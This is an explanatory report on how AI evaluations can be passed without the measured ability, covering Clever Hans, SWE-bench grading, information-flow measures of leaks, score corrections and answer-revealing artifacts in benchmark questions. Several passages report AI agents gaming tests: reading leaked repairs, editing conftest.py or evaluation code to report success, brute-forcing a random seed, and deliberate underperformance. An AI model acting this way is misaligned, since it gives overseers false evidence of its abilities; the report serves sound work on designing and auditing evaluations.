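# Evaluation protocols defeated by side channels: when a test can be passed without the ability it measures

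## What is a side channel in a test of ability?

A side channel in a test of ability is a path by which unintended information or control lets a test-taker succeed without the ability that testers infer from the score. That ability, called the intended capability, might be arithmetic in a test of sums or repairing software in a programming test. The problem is old. The textbook case is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioners' unintended cues. It matters more now because developers and governments rely on test scores to judge what AI systems can do, and those systems can search the web, open files and run programs during the test.

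In 1904, Wilhelm von Osten was exhibiting a horse named Hans in Berlin. Hans appeared to count, add, read, spell and know the calendar, and gave most of his answers by tapping a forefoot. That September, thirteen people, including a circus manager, the director of the zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, examined the pair. To look for tricks, one watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and others his hands, but they saw none. Their report, reprinted in Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans*, ruled out deliberate signals and unintentional ones "of the kind which are at present familiar".

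Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, then ran experiments in which he first varied what the questioner knew. When numerals were held up so that only Hans could see them, he tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the numeral. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the experimenters repeated each sum knowing the result, he got 29 of 31 right. The control failed once, when Hans answered 4 of 14 calendar questions correctly and it turned out that his keeper was standing by and knew the days in question.

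So the answers came from the people. To find out how, Pfungst put blinders on the horse and sorted the trials by whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans strained so hard to look round that some trials stayed undecided. Von Osten had at first allowed only small blinders, and the two sets of results differ in an instructive way:

| | Questioner not seen | Undecided | Questioner seen |
|---|---|---|---|
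| Large blinders (102 trials) | 6% correct of 35 | 18% of 11 | 89% of 56 |
| Small blinders (108 trials) | 24% correct of 25 | 72% of 39 | 82% of 44 |

Von Osten counted the undecided trials as ones in which Hans could not see the questioner. With the small blinders, that count gives about 53% correct, and anyone who accepted it would have concluded that Hans did not need to see the questioner.

The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. After posing a problem, the questioner bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4, stayed bent until the count reached 14, and got 14. He also played the horse's part in the laboratory, tapping while people thought of numbers. Of 25 people, none of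 whom knew the purpose, all but two made the same involuntary movements, which seldom amounted to a millimeter. Hans was remarkably good at seeing small movements, but the questioner did the arithmetic.

Machine learning researchers still use the horse's name. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a paper on clinical speech data, defines the Clever Hans effect as strong performance that comes from irrelevant features that happen to correlate with the right answers. It cites Haynes and colleagues, who covered the lungs in chest X-rays and found that some models still classified COVID-19 just as well.

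### The parts of an AI evaluation

Von Osten's yard held a questioner, a horse and some onlookers. A modern evaluation has more parts, and a software-repair task shows most of them. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, from real bug reports and the programmers' repairs. In one report, the code that checks new usernames in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, accepts a name with a line break at the end. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the human repair, which changes the last symbol of a text pattern in two places.

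The task consists of the bug report, the project's code before the repair, and a rule for success. Codebases in SWE-bench average 438,000 lines, so much of the work is finding the two lines that matter. The candidate, the system under test, must return a patch, which is a file of edits. A grader turns that output into a score. Here the grader is a program that applies the patch and runs two sets of checks. The first set failed before the human repair and passed after it. The second set passed both before and after the repair, and should still pass. The candidate does not see these checks. If the patch passes them all, the task counts as resolved, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved. Other evaluations use a judge, a person or AI model that compares candidates or identifies which candidate is which.

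A harness is the software that presents the task, runs the candidate's actions and collects the output for grading. What it permits determines whether the test is of a language model or an agent. A language model by itself turns text into more text. Jimenez and colleagues tested models this way. A keyword search picked some files from the codebase, the harness pasted them into the prompt, and the model wrote a patch in one go. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose its next step. On the Django task, an agent can list folders, search the code, try an edit and run it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the model and its harness together. The trace is the full record of what the agent read, did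 and submitted in one run.

The evaluation protocol is everything between the task and the score, including the materials, tools, permissions, feedback, grader and judges. It can give away the answer even when the task itself is good.

### Leaks of information and leaks of control

The term "side channel" comes from computer security. *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers*, by Kelsey, Schneier and colleagues, introduced it for codebreaking that uses data from a cipher's implementation. The paper built on Kocher's finding, in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, that the time a computer takes over its calculations can reveal an entire secret key. The term applies to tests of ability by analogy. A well-designed cipher can leak secret information through the machine that runs it, much as the person asking a fair arithmetic question can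 give away the answer.

Some side channels, like Hans's, give the candidate information it should not have. In some SWE-bench tasks, the repository still contained later versions of the code, including the repair, and agents have found them by searching the project's history. The leaked information need not be the answer itself. Jimenez and colleagues deliberately tested a mild version of this by giving models exactly the files that the human repair had edited. The share of tasks that Claude 2, their best model, resolved rose from 1.96% to 4.8%, and to 5.9% when they also removed all code more than 15 lines from an edited line. Part of that gain probably comes from the shorter input, since models of the time handled long texts poorly. But knowing where to look clearly helps, so the researchers kept these results separate from their main score.

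Other side channels give the candidate control over the scoring. Many Python projects run their tests with a program called pytest, which reads settings from a file in the project named conftest.py. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, point out that on SWE-bench an edit to this file can alter how pytest evaluates a submission. An agent with permission to edit the project may therefore be able to change how its own work is tested. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites agents that modified evaluation code so that it reported success regardless of how they had done.

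Each kind of side channel needs its own fix. Hiding the answer, as Pfungst did, prevents leaks such as a solution left in a readable folder, but stopping a candidate from rewriting the marking requires locking the grader. Agents bring both problems because they can write and run code. Evaluators writing for NIST, the US standards institute, observed in late 2025 that this freedom opens many new routes to a solution that nobody planned.

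### When a score stops supporting the claim

Shao and colleagues say that an evaluation has protocol validity when the intended capability remains necessary for earning the score. Passing such an evaluation is evidence of the ability. If a side channel lets candidates pass without the ability, a pass no longer shows that a candidate has it, even if that candidate did the work honestly, unless someone checks how the candidate passed.

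A test can meet the condition even if some able candidates fail it. Many evaluations do fail able candidates. *Log analysis* reports that researchers at Transluce, an AI research group, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing Python packages that the standard set-up lacked. The earlier score was too low, but any successes it recorded could still have been genuine.

The tester's purpose determines whether a path is "unintended". NIST says explicitly that, for measurement, the evaluator's intent matters, not the model's. Whether the model broke a stated rule, or should have known better, is a separate question. By the same reasoning, von Osten could have been entirely honest, as Stumpf believed he was, even though the horse could not add.

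The same act can be a shortcut in one test and good work in another. One task that Shao and colleagues audited asked for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any 16 items in order, with as few comparisons as possible. The agent wrote out a published 60-comparison design and got full marks. An engineer who needed such a network would do the same, but the task was supposed to measure the ability to search for one, and the trace contains no search. Anthropic describes an opposite case, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 was given a flight-booking problem, found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and failed the test as written. To settle such cases, evaluators need a statement of what the test is meant to measure.

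For the cases that do count as failures, Shao and colleagues describe three successive steps, labelled Expose, Exploit and Mislead. The protocol makes a shortcut available, the candidate uses it, and the resulting score overstates the ability the test is meant to measure. An exposure is the first step alone, meaning that a side channel is available, whether or not anyone uses it.

Each step can occur without the next. In one task, the agent had to write a fast hash join, a method for matching records from two tables, and the set-up had left the expected count and checksum in the test folder. The agent could have passed by returning those two values, but it wrote a real join and never read them. In other runs, an agent opened a file of held-out data but didn't use it in its submission, so the score remained valid. An agent can also copy leaked labels and get no credit for them.

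The last step can happen without the second. An agent asked to summarize a book chapter read the chapter and stopped without writing anything. The harness's check marked the empty submission invalid, but the harness still gave it a perfect score. The agent had used no strategy, so a search of its trace for suspicious behavior would have found nothing.

Keeping these steps apart matters when reading published figures. Shao and colleagues' abstract reports evidence of "exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7% of the tasks in AutoLab, a set of 36 research and engineering problems. Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting how it is computed instead of doing the task. According to their appendix, the 24 tasks behind this percentage are the ones with an exposure. In at least one of them, a sorting task whose timed trials all reused the same input, the agent wrote a genuine sort. The 66.7%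 therefore measures how many tasks have an exposure, not how often agents cheated. It is still a serious finding about the benchmark's construction, because a later agent may exploit an exposure that this one did not. To learn how far a shortcut distorts a score, a tester has to compare results on the same tasks with the shortcut open and closed.

Three faults resemble side channels but need separate treatment. First, training on test items gives the model the answers before the test begins. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the human repair or exact details of the problem text for some SWE-bench tasks. Second, a metric can measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the tests for some SWE-Bench Pro tasks check so little of the requested feature that incomplete repairs pass. Third, a candidate may deliberately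 underperform, which hides an ability instead of faking one. These distinctions are not perfectly sharp, since an incomplete set of tests becomes a shortcut once an agent learns to target it.

A leak most obviously benefits the candidate, but it can also benefit a judge or a developer. In a Turing test, where the judge must tell a person from a machine by conversation, a judge who learns the answer some other way looks perceptive without being so. Anthropic describes development teams that "hill-climb" on evaluations, changing their system in whatever direction raises the score. A team that always keeps the best-scoring version will tend to keep versions that exploit a leak, and may never learn that the leak exists. Von Osten was in a similar position. According to Stumpf, Hans was rewarded with carrots and bread over years of lessons and learned to attend ever more closely to his master's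 posture, while von Osten believed he was teaching arithmetic.

Side channels put honest candidates at a disadvantage whenever someone compares scores. NIST notes that loopholes in effect penalize models that follow the intent of their instructions more closely.

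## How can the size of a leak be measured?

Pfungst's trials with the whispered numbers showed how much the questioner's cue raised one horse's score. A tester may also want to know, before any candidate takes the test, how much a cue reveals to anyone able to pick it up. Quantitative information flow, a theory from computer security, measures how much a system's visible behavior reveals about a secret. In a test, the secret is the right answer and the visible behavior is whatever the side channel exposes.

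### Guessing the answer in one try

Imagine an adversary who gets a single guess at a secret. With nothing else to go on, the adversary should name the most probable value. After seeing a signal, the adversary revises the probabilities and again names the most probable value. The theory compares the chance of success in the two situations. If the secret x has probability π(x), and the signal y appears with probability C(x, y) when the secret is x, then:

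V(before) = the largest π(x)

V(after) = the sum, over all signals y, of the largest π(x) · C(x, y)

Min-entropy leakage = log₂ [V(after) / V(before)]

The unit is the bit, and a leak of one bit doubles the chance of guessing right. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019), in *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, give an example with three equally likely secrets and a signal that takes four values. Calling the secrets A, B and C, the adversary's best guesses are:

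| Signal | How often it appears | Best guess | Chance that the guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | A | 2/3 |
| 2 | 5/18 | B | 3/5 |
| 3 | 5/36 | B | 3/5 |
| 4 | 1/12 | B | 1 |

Averaging the last column, weighted by the second, gives a success rate of 2/3. This is twice the rate of 1/3 without the signal, so the leak is log₂ 2, or one bit. Signal 4 reveals the secret completely, while signals 2 and 3 leave real doubt. Alvim and colleagues note that a pessimist could use the worst signal instead of the average. In a test, a modest average leak may likewise come from a few questions whose answers are fully exposed.

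Earlier work mostly used Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Geoffrey Smith argued in 2009 that it can mislead when the attacker has only one guess. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) compares two programs that handle a 64-bit secret. The first sometimes prints the whole secret, which gives an attacker with one guess a better than one in eight chance of getting it right. The second always prints only the last 9 bits, so a single guess succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁵. Yet the second program still leaks more by Shannon's measure. Most tests accept one answer per question, so Smith's measure fits them better.

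Bits can still mislead anyone thinking in test scores. A leak that raises the success rate from 1% to 2% is one bit, and so is one that raises it from 50% to 100%. Alvim and colleagues also define an additive version, V(after) minus V(before), which is 1 percentage point in the first case and 50 in the second. A tester who reports bits should therefore also give the two success rates.

The size of a leak also depends on the scoring rule. The textbook *The Science of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith and five co-authors, 2020) generalizes the theory with a "gain function" that sets what each guess is worth. It can cover partial credit, penalties for wrong answers, or several attempts. Suppose the adversary in the example above gets two guesses. Every signal leaves at most two possible secrets, so the success rate rises from 2/3 before the signal to 100% after it. The signal is the same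 as before, but the leak is now log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits. A tester who lets candidates submit several answers should measure the leak under that rule.

### Using a skill-free baseline

These formulas need the exact probability of every signal, which nobody has for a real test. In practice, testers can instead use a skill-free baseline, the score of a candidate built to lack the intended capability. For example, a tester might train a program on the suspected leak alone and see how often it gets the right answer.

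Security researchers already estimate leaks this way. In *F-BLEAU*, Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019) run a system many times on known secrets, train a classifier to guess the secret from the output, and use its error rate to estimate that of the best possible adversary. Romanelli, Palamidessi and colleagues (2020) extend the method to other gain functions in *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning*. They define V(after) as the highest expected gain that any guessing rule can achieve. A trained model is one such rule, so its expected gain is at most V(after), and its accuracy estimates a lower bound on the leak.

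Both papers are about security, with examples such as passports and location data. Applying the result to test questions is this report's inference, and it requires little more than treating the right answer as the secret and the exposed material as the signal.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple text classifier that was given only half of each question in a test with three possible labels. It labelled 67% correctly without the half needed to work out the answer. If the three labels are equally likely, the leak is at least log₂(0.67 × 3), or about 1.0 bit. Knowing the answer for certain would be log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The labels were slightly uneven, and always choosing the most common one would have scored 34.3%. Using that figure lowers the estimate to 0.97 bits.

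The bound holds for the classifier's true accuracy, so the tester must score it on questions it did not see in training, and on enough of them that luck has little effect. A baseline that scores well above chance proves that a leak exists, but one that scores at chance does not rule a leak out. Cherubin and colleagues point out that no learning method is best for every system, and recommend trying several. Gururangan and colleagues tried two other classifiers and got similar results, which makes it less likely that 67% reflects a quirk of one program. A much more capable model might still score higher.

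### Why the observer's computing power matters

Suppose a test folder contains an encrypted file of the answers. In Shannon's theory, the file carries as much information as the plain answers, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But the file is useless to a candidate that can't break the encryption. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) make the same point using intercepted messages in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, and define a measure of information that depends on what the observer can compute.

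Their measure starts with a family of predictors, such as all the models that one can get by training a given neural network. The tester finds the member of the family that best predicts the answers without seeing the signal, and then the member that does best with it. The score for each is its average surprise, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the correct answer. The drop in surprise is the usable information:

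Usable information = surprise without the signal − surprise with the signal

If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's measure. For any smaller family, processing the signal can increase the usable information, though it can't increase Shannon's measure. For example, decrypting a message adds nothing to what it contains in principle, but lets a reader of plain English use it. Encryption is the extreme case, but *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that data can also hold a lot of information in a highly nonlinear form from which a given model can extract little.

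Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, applied the measure to benchmarks. It requires training a model twice, once with the input and once with an empty string in its place. They used BERT, a 2018 language model, on the same three-label test as Gururangan and colleagues. The half-question that leaks the label held 0.55 to 0.59 usable bits, depending on the label, compared with 1.06 to 1.31 for the full question. The other half alone held almost none. These figures don't conflict with the 1.0 bit above, because min-entropy leakage depends only on whether the top guess is right, while usable information also depends on the probability the model gave the correct answer.

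Ethayarajh and colleagues also score individual questions, which helps a tester find the ones that leak the most. Hewitt and colleagues developed a variant that measures how much usable information one signal adds to another. This matters when a test has several leaks, because the sizes of two leaks can't simply be summed if they carry the same information. In a dataset for detecting hate speech, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 50 potentially offensive words held 0.490 usable bits about the label. The words still added 0.482 bits for a model that already had the text's overall sentiment, so the two signals hardly overlapped.

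If one family of predictors contains another, and both can match the overall frequencies of the answers, the task is at least as easy for the larger family. A leak therefore can't shrink when the observer gains new abilities and keeps the old ones. A newer AI model may not keep every ability of an older one, but it may be able to use a leak that no model could use last year. Shao and colleagues constructed an example using a test of repeated choices with uncertain rewards, where a random-number generator created the environment from a visible starting number, or seed. An agent tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the first round, and then picked the best option every time. The information was already available, but using it required an agent that could write and run the search. A baseline measured with an older model may therefore understate the leak for a newer one.

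### Correcting a score for the baseline

Once testers have a skill-free baseline, they may want to subtract it. The usual correction, for a score S and a baseline b, is:

Corrected score = (S − b) / (1 − b)

The formula assumes that the candidate can truly answer a share p of the questions and succeeds on the rest at the baseline rate b. Its score is then S = p + (1 − p)b, which gives p = (S − b)/(1 − b). With a baseline of 0.25 (blind guessing among four options), a score of 0.80 is corrected to 0.55/0.75, or 0.73. If a leak raises the baseline to 0.50, the same score is corrected to 0.30/0.50, or 0.60.

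When the baseline is blind guessing, the formula is equivalent to the exam rule that deducts a fraction of a mark for each wrong answer. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, gives one point for a correct answer and deducts 1/(k − 1) for a wrong one, where k is the number of options. With four options, 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones earn 80 − 20/3 points, or 73.3 out of 100, which matches the formula.

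Researchers choose b in different ways. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses the accuracy of uniform random guessing, and *MuseBench* (2026) does the same but calculates it separately for each question because the number of options varies. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses the accuracy of the best constant answer, which is higher when some answers are more common than others. A baseline that exploits a leak extends this approach. The choice of b should match what a failing candidate actually does. For two tasks whose answers are long sequences, the same 2026 paper on transformer theories sets b to zero, because models that fail them score near zero rather than near the best constant answer's score.

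The correction can be very inaccurate if the leaked questions are harder or easier than the others. Suppose a test has 100 questions with answers too long to guess, and a readable file contains the answers to 50 of them. A program that only copies the file scores 0.50. A candidate that also copies it, and solves 30 of the other 50 by itself, scores 0.80. The corrected score of 0.60 applies the candidate's success rate on the unleaked questions, 30 out of 50, to the leaked ones, which is reasonable if both halves are equally hard. But if the file covers the hardest questions, the candidate might have solved none of them unaided, and its true score would be 0.30, while if the file covers the easiest, it might have solved them all, and its true score could be 0.80.

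An honest candidate fares worst. If it never opens the file and scores 0.40 on its own work, the correction gives −0.20.

The data behind the 67% can be used to check this correction on real models. Gururangan and colleagues labeled questions Easy if their classifier got them right and Hard if it didn't, then tested models on the full questions. One model scored 84.7%, which gives a corrected score of 0.54 with b = 0.67. If it had followed the same cues as the classifier and used real ability only where they failed, it would have got every Easy question right and 54% of the Hard ones. It actually got 92.4% and 69.4%. The 69.4% isn't a clean measure of ability either, because some guesses succeed and, as the researchers warn, the Hard questions may contain other cues.

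So the correction is rough, and it is most useful when readers can also see S and b. When b is 1, as it was for the harness that gave an empty submission a perfect score, the formula divides by zero, and no correction can recover anything from the score.

### Measuring the score inflation gap

It is better to close the leak and see what happens. The score inflation gap is the score with a shortcut available minus the score on the same tasks with it removed. Shao and colleagues call it the Mislead gap:

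G = S(exploit) − S(intended)

Unlike min-entropy leakage, G also covers leaks of control, where there may be no secret to guess. G was 1.00, the whole score, for the empty submission.

A tester can get the second score in several ways. In a repaired rerun, the tester fixes the fault and runs the candidate again. If the fault lies only in the grader, rescoring the saved submissions may be enough, as Shao and colleagues did for the empty submission. In an ablation, the tester removes only the leaked information. One of their constructed tasks was to chart which variables cause which, but the program that generated the data always listed causes before effects. A method that used this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it, a gap of 0.621. A tester can also use a paired baseline, which is a score already recorded on the same tasks without the shortcut. Without any such comparison,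 an auditor can show that a candidate used a leak but can't measure how much it inflated the score, and Shao and colleagues report no gap in those cases.

The comparison's accuracy depends on how closely the two conditions match in other respects. Cutting off internet access to hide a published solution also removes manuals that an honest engineer would consult, so the measured gap may be too large. When Jimenez and colleagues instead gave models the exact files to edit, part of the gain probably came from the shorter input.

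Sorting runs by what the agent did is an even weaker way to measure a leak. On a set of science problems, Shao and colleagues report a gap of 0.447, which equals the difference between the average score of runs whose answers closely matched the source paper (0.850) and that of the remaining runs (0.403). Runs in which an agent finds and follows a paper may also differ from the others in persistence or luck. Rerunning the problems with the paper out of reach would rule out that explanation.

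A leak can cause a large gap on one task but a much smaller error in the headline score, which averages over all tasks. If a leak adds 0.60 to the score on each affected task, and one task in ten is affected, closing it lowers the benchmark average by 0.06.

### The leak available and the leak used

A skill-free baseline estimates what a leak makes available, while G measures what one candidate gained from it. The first depends on the test and on what kind of observer is looking, and the second also depends on the candidate's own ability and behavior. Suppose again that a file gives away half the answers, and that the leaked and unleaked questions are equally hard. Three candidates take the test:

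| Candidate | Score with the file removed | Score with the file present | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, copies from the file | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Middling, ignores the file | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Strong, copies from the file | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The same leak is available in every row. The strong candidate gains little because it could already solve most of what the file contains, so a small gap doesn't show that a leak is small. A gap of zero doesn't show that the test is safe either. The agent that wrote a real hash join had the expected answers in its folder but didn't read them. A gap measured on one candidate also can't be subtracted from another's score. Subtracting 0.40 from all three scores would leave the middling candidate with 0.10, although it earned all of its 0.50.

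## How do test questions give away their own answers?

The wording of a test question can give away its answer, even when no stray file reveals it. The best-studied case is natural language inference, a three-label test on which a simple classifier scored 67% when given only half of each question.

### Clues from the people who wrote the questions

Each question in natural language inference has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The test-taker must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In 2015, Bowman and colleagues built SNLI, a set of about 570,000 labelled pairs. They showed online workers a photo caption and asked them to write three hypotheses, one for each label, so the workers knew the right answer while writing each hypothesis.

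Gururangan and colleagues traced several habits the workers fell into. An easy way to write something definitely true is to make the caption vaguer, so "animal" and "outdoors" point to entailment. To write something that might be true, workers often added a purpose or an adjective, which made neutral hypotheses longer. For contradictions, they used words like "no" and "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The instructions may have encouraged these habits, since the sample caption described two dogs running through a field, and the sample hypotheses described animals outdoors, puppies running to catch a stick, and pets sitting on a couch.

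Each of these sentences is fine by itself. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) point out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a person who checks questions one at a time can't see the fault, because it is a pattern across the whole dataset. Even the words that best predicted the answer were rare, so the classifier must have combined many small clues.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the same kind of check on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). Their classifier, which saw only the hypothesis, did better than always choosing the most common label on six of them. It scored 69% on SNLI, against 34% for the most common label, and 56% on MultiNLI, a successor with more varied text, against 35%. People wrote the hypotheses in both of these datasets, which showed the largest relative gains. But the hypotheses also gave away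 many answers in one dataset that a program had converted from older annotations, where the classifier scored 87% and the best published result was 81%.

Language models now write many test questions, and these questions also contain clues to their answers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) applies the same check to hypotheses written by language models and reports similar results. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked much better on other models' hypotheses than on human ones, which suggests that different models produce similar clues.

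### Multiple choice without the question

For multiple choice, the equivalent check is to hide the question and show only the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, did this with four language models on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 cases, the model scored higher than it would have by always picking the most common answer letter. Llama 2 scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, a four-option test of common sense, without seeing the text the options were meant to complete. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have given the answers away.

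To check whether the models had memorized the test, the researchers showed them each question with four blank options or with the right answer copied into all four slots. A model could do well only by remembering the correct letter, and scores hardly rose above the baseline.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, went further and trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They then tested it on questions it hadn't trained on:

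| Benchmark | Chance | Score from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro was meant to be a harder MMLU. Its makers used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, raising the number of options per question from four to ten. This cut the score expected from random guessing by more than half, but the score from the options alone rose slightly. Wrong answers written by a language model seem easy to tell from right ones. On an imitation of MMLU in which a language model wrote both the questions and the options, the classifier scored 61%.

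Newer models can do well when they see only the answer options, even without special training. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested twelve models this way. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a test of grade-school science. The researchers also read 180 of the models' written explanations and found that the models sometimes relied on a shallow cue. For example, given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because it doesn't belong in a kitchen. This was the correct answer, but the hidden question was about exothermic reactions.

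In other cases, the model guessed what the question was and answered that. On ARC, its guess matched the meaning of the real question 83% of the time when it got the right answer this way, compared with 9% when it got the wrong answer. Balepur and colleagues argue that this kind of success isn't a flaw in the same sense, because it takes some knowledge of science. I think that's fair if the test is only meant to measure knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model could answer without the options. The researchers also can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training.

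*From Small to Large* (2026) reports tests of twelve current models on four medical benchmarks. The strongest could reconstruct about 25% of the hidden questions from the options. The models also did much worse when they saw the questions without the options. Small models trailed larger ones by 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 without, so multiple choice hid part of the gap. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that scores on news questions fell by an average of 11.0 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.3 for GPT-4o mini when the models had to answer without options. Leaks in the wording don't explain all of these drops, because options also allow lucky guesses and show how specific an answer should be.

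### Image questions without the image

Tests of vision have the same problem. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*Mirage*, 2026) gave four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six visual benchmarks with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. Luck can explain some of this but not most of it, since a model that normally scores 80% on four-option questions would keep only 31% of its accuracy by guessing.

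The same researchers trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a test about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, and without seeing any X-rays, it beat all the leading models they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways a model can answer visual questions without the visual input. It may have learned the answer in earlier training, as when a question asks how tall a refrigerator is, or it may learn patterns in the test itself, such as which answers are most common. To detect the second, they train a text-only model on four-fifths of a benchmark's questions and test it on the remaining fifth, repeating with a different fifth each time until they have scored every question. They then compare the result with the same model's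 score before training.

On MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge with images, training made almost no difference (34.2 before, 33.6 after). Yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, probably by using what it already knew. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, training raised the text-only score from 24.7 to 42.7. VSI-Bench's questions come from templates, and more than half of its counting questions have the answer "2".

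### Regularities in machine-generated tasks

Programs that generate tasks can leave patterns in them, just as people do. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examines tests of whether a model can detect when a question can't be answered from an image. In part of one benchmark, a classifier could perfectly separate the unanswerable questions from the answerable ones using only their text, because the designers had created the unanswerable ones by removing options or using stock phrases. In part of another, marks left by covering up information in the images revealed which questions were unanswerable.

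A stronger candidate can exploit how the generator works. In Shao and colleagues' causal-discovery task, using the order of the variables raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639 because the order revealed the direction of cause. Direction is normally the hard part to determine, since a correlation is the same both ways. The agent's program considered only earlier variables as possible causes of each later one, which left an ordinary regression problem. The program broke no rule, and assumptions about structure are normal in this field, so a reviewer would have to know how the generator ordered its output to see anything wrong.

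Their other case is a bandit task, a test of repeated choices, with a visible random seed. One agent searched for the seed, and another wrote the number 42 into its program as the seed. Knowing the seed made it possible to reconstruct the hidden payoffs, which raised the score from about 0.4 for a genuine strategy to a perfect 1.0.

Shao and colleagues built both cases to test their auditing method, so the cases don't show how often this happens. In the audits with complete records, generator patterns accounted for only 7 of the 352 runs with misleading scores. Such runs may be undercounted, though, because the code they produce looks normal.

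### Does a leak mean that models use it?

A partial-input baseline is a model that sees only part of each question. Gururangan and colleagues took the success of such a model on SNLI as strong evidence that full models, which see both sentences, also rely on the clues. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) disagreed in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They argue that a model that sees only part of each question has to learn the clues, but one that sees the whole question may learn the task properly.

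They tested this by picking questions that a model could answer from clues in the hypothesis and rewriting the premise so that the right label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. The clues still point to the old label, so a model that followed them would get every rewritten question wrong.

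RoBERTa, a language model trained on SNLI, got about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI questions right, so it was clearly using the premise. But it scored 91% on the ordinary test, and only 42% on the rewritten questions whose label changed from neutral to entailment. The paper's title therefore overstates its results, which show that the model used the premise often but not always. The rewritten questions may also have been harder for other reasons.

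A successful baseline shows that a shortcut exists, but finding out whether a model takes it requires another experiment. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes one for models that look for the error in an agent's record, in which the researchers move one clue, leave the error where it is, and see whether the model's answer changes. This is harder to settle with images. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that a model's output doesn't reveal whether it ignored an image it was given. Getting the same answer with and without the image is only indirect evidence that the model ignored it, since a model might look at the image and reach an answer it could have guessed without it.

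A failed baseline doesn't prove that a dataset is free of giveaways. Feng and colleagues built a counterexample by adding a code word to each sentence of an SNLI question. If the premise has word A, then B in the hypothesis means entailment, F means contradiction and D means neutral. With other code words in the premise, B, D and F stand for different labels. The code therefore doesn't help a model that sees only one sentence, but a model that sees both can score 100% without understanding either.

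Feng and colleagues looked for something similar in the real SNLI. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the questions it had previously missed. In one case the noun was "camera", and the model correctly marked "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction. They say the extra word looks useless to a person, which is debatable because people near cameras are often smiling. But the model saw only one word of the premise, so it couldn't have compared the two sentences as the test intends.

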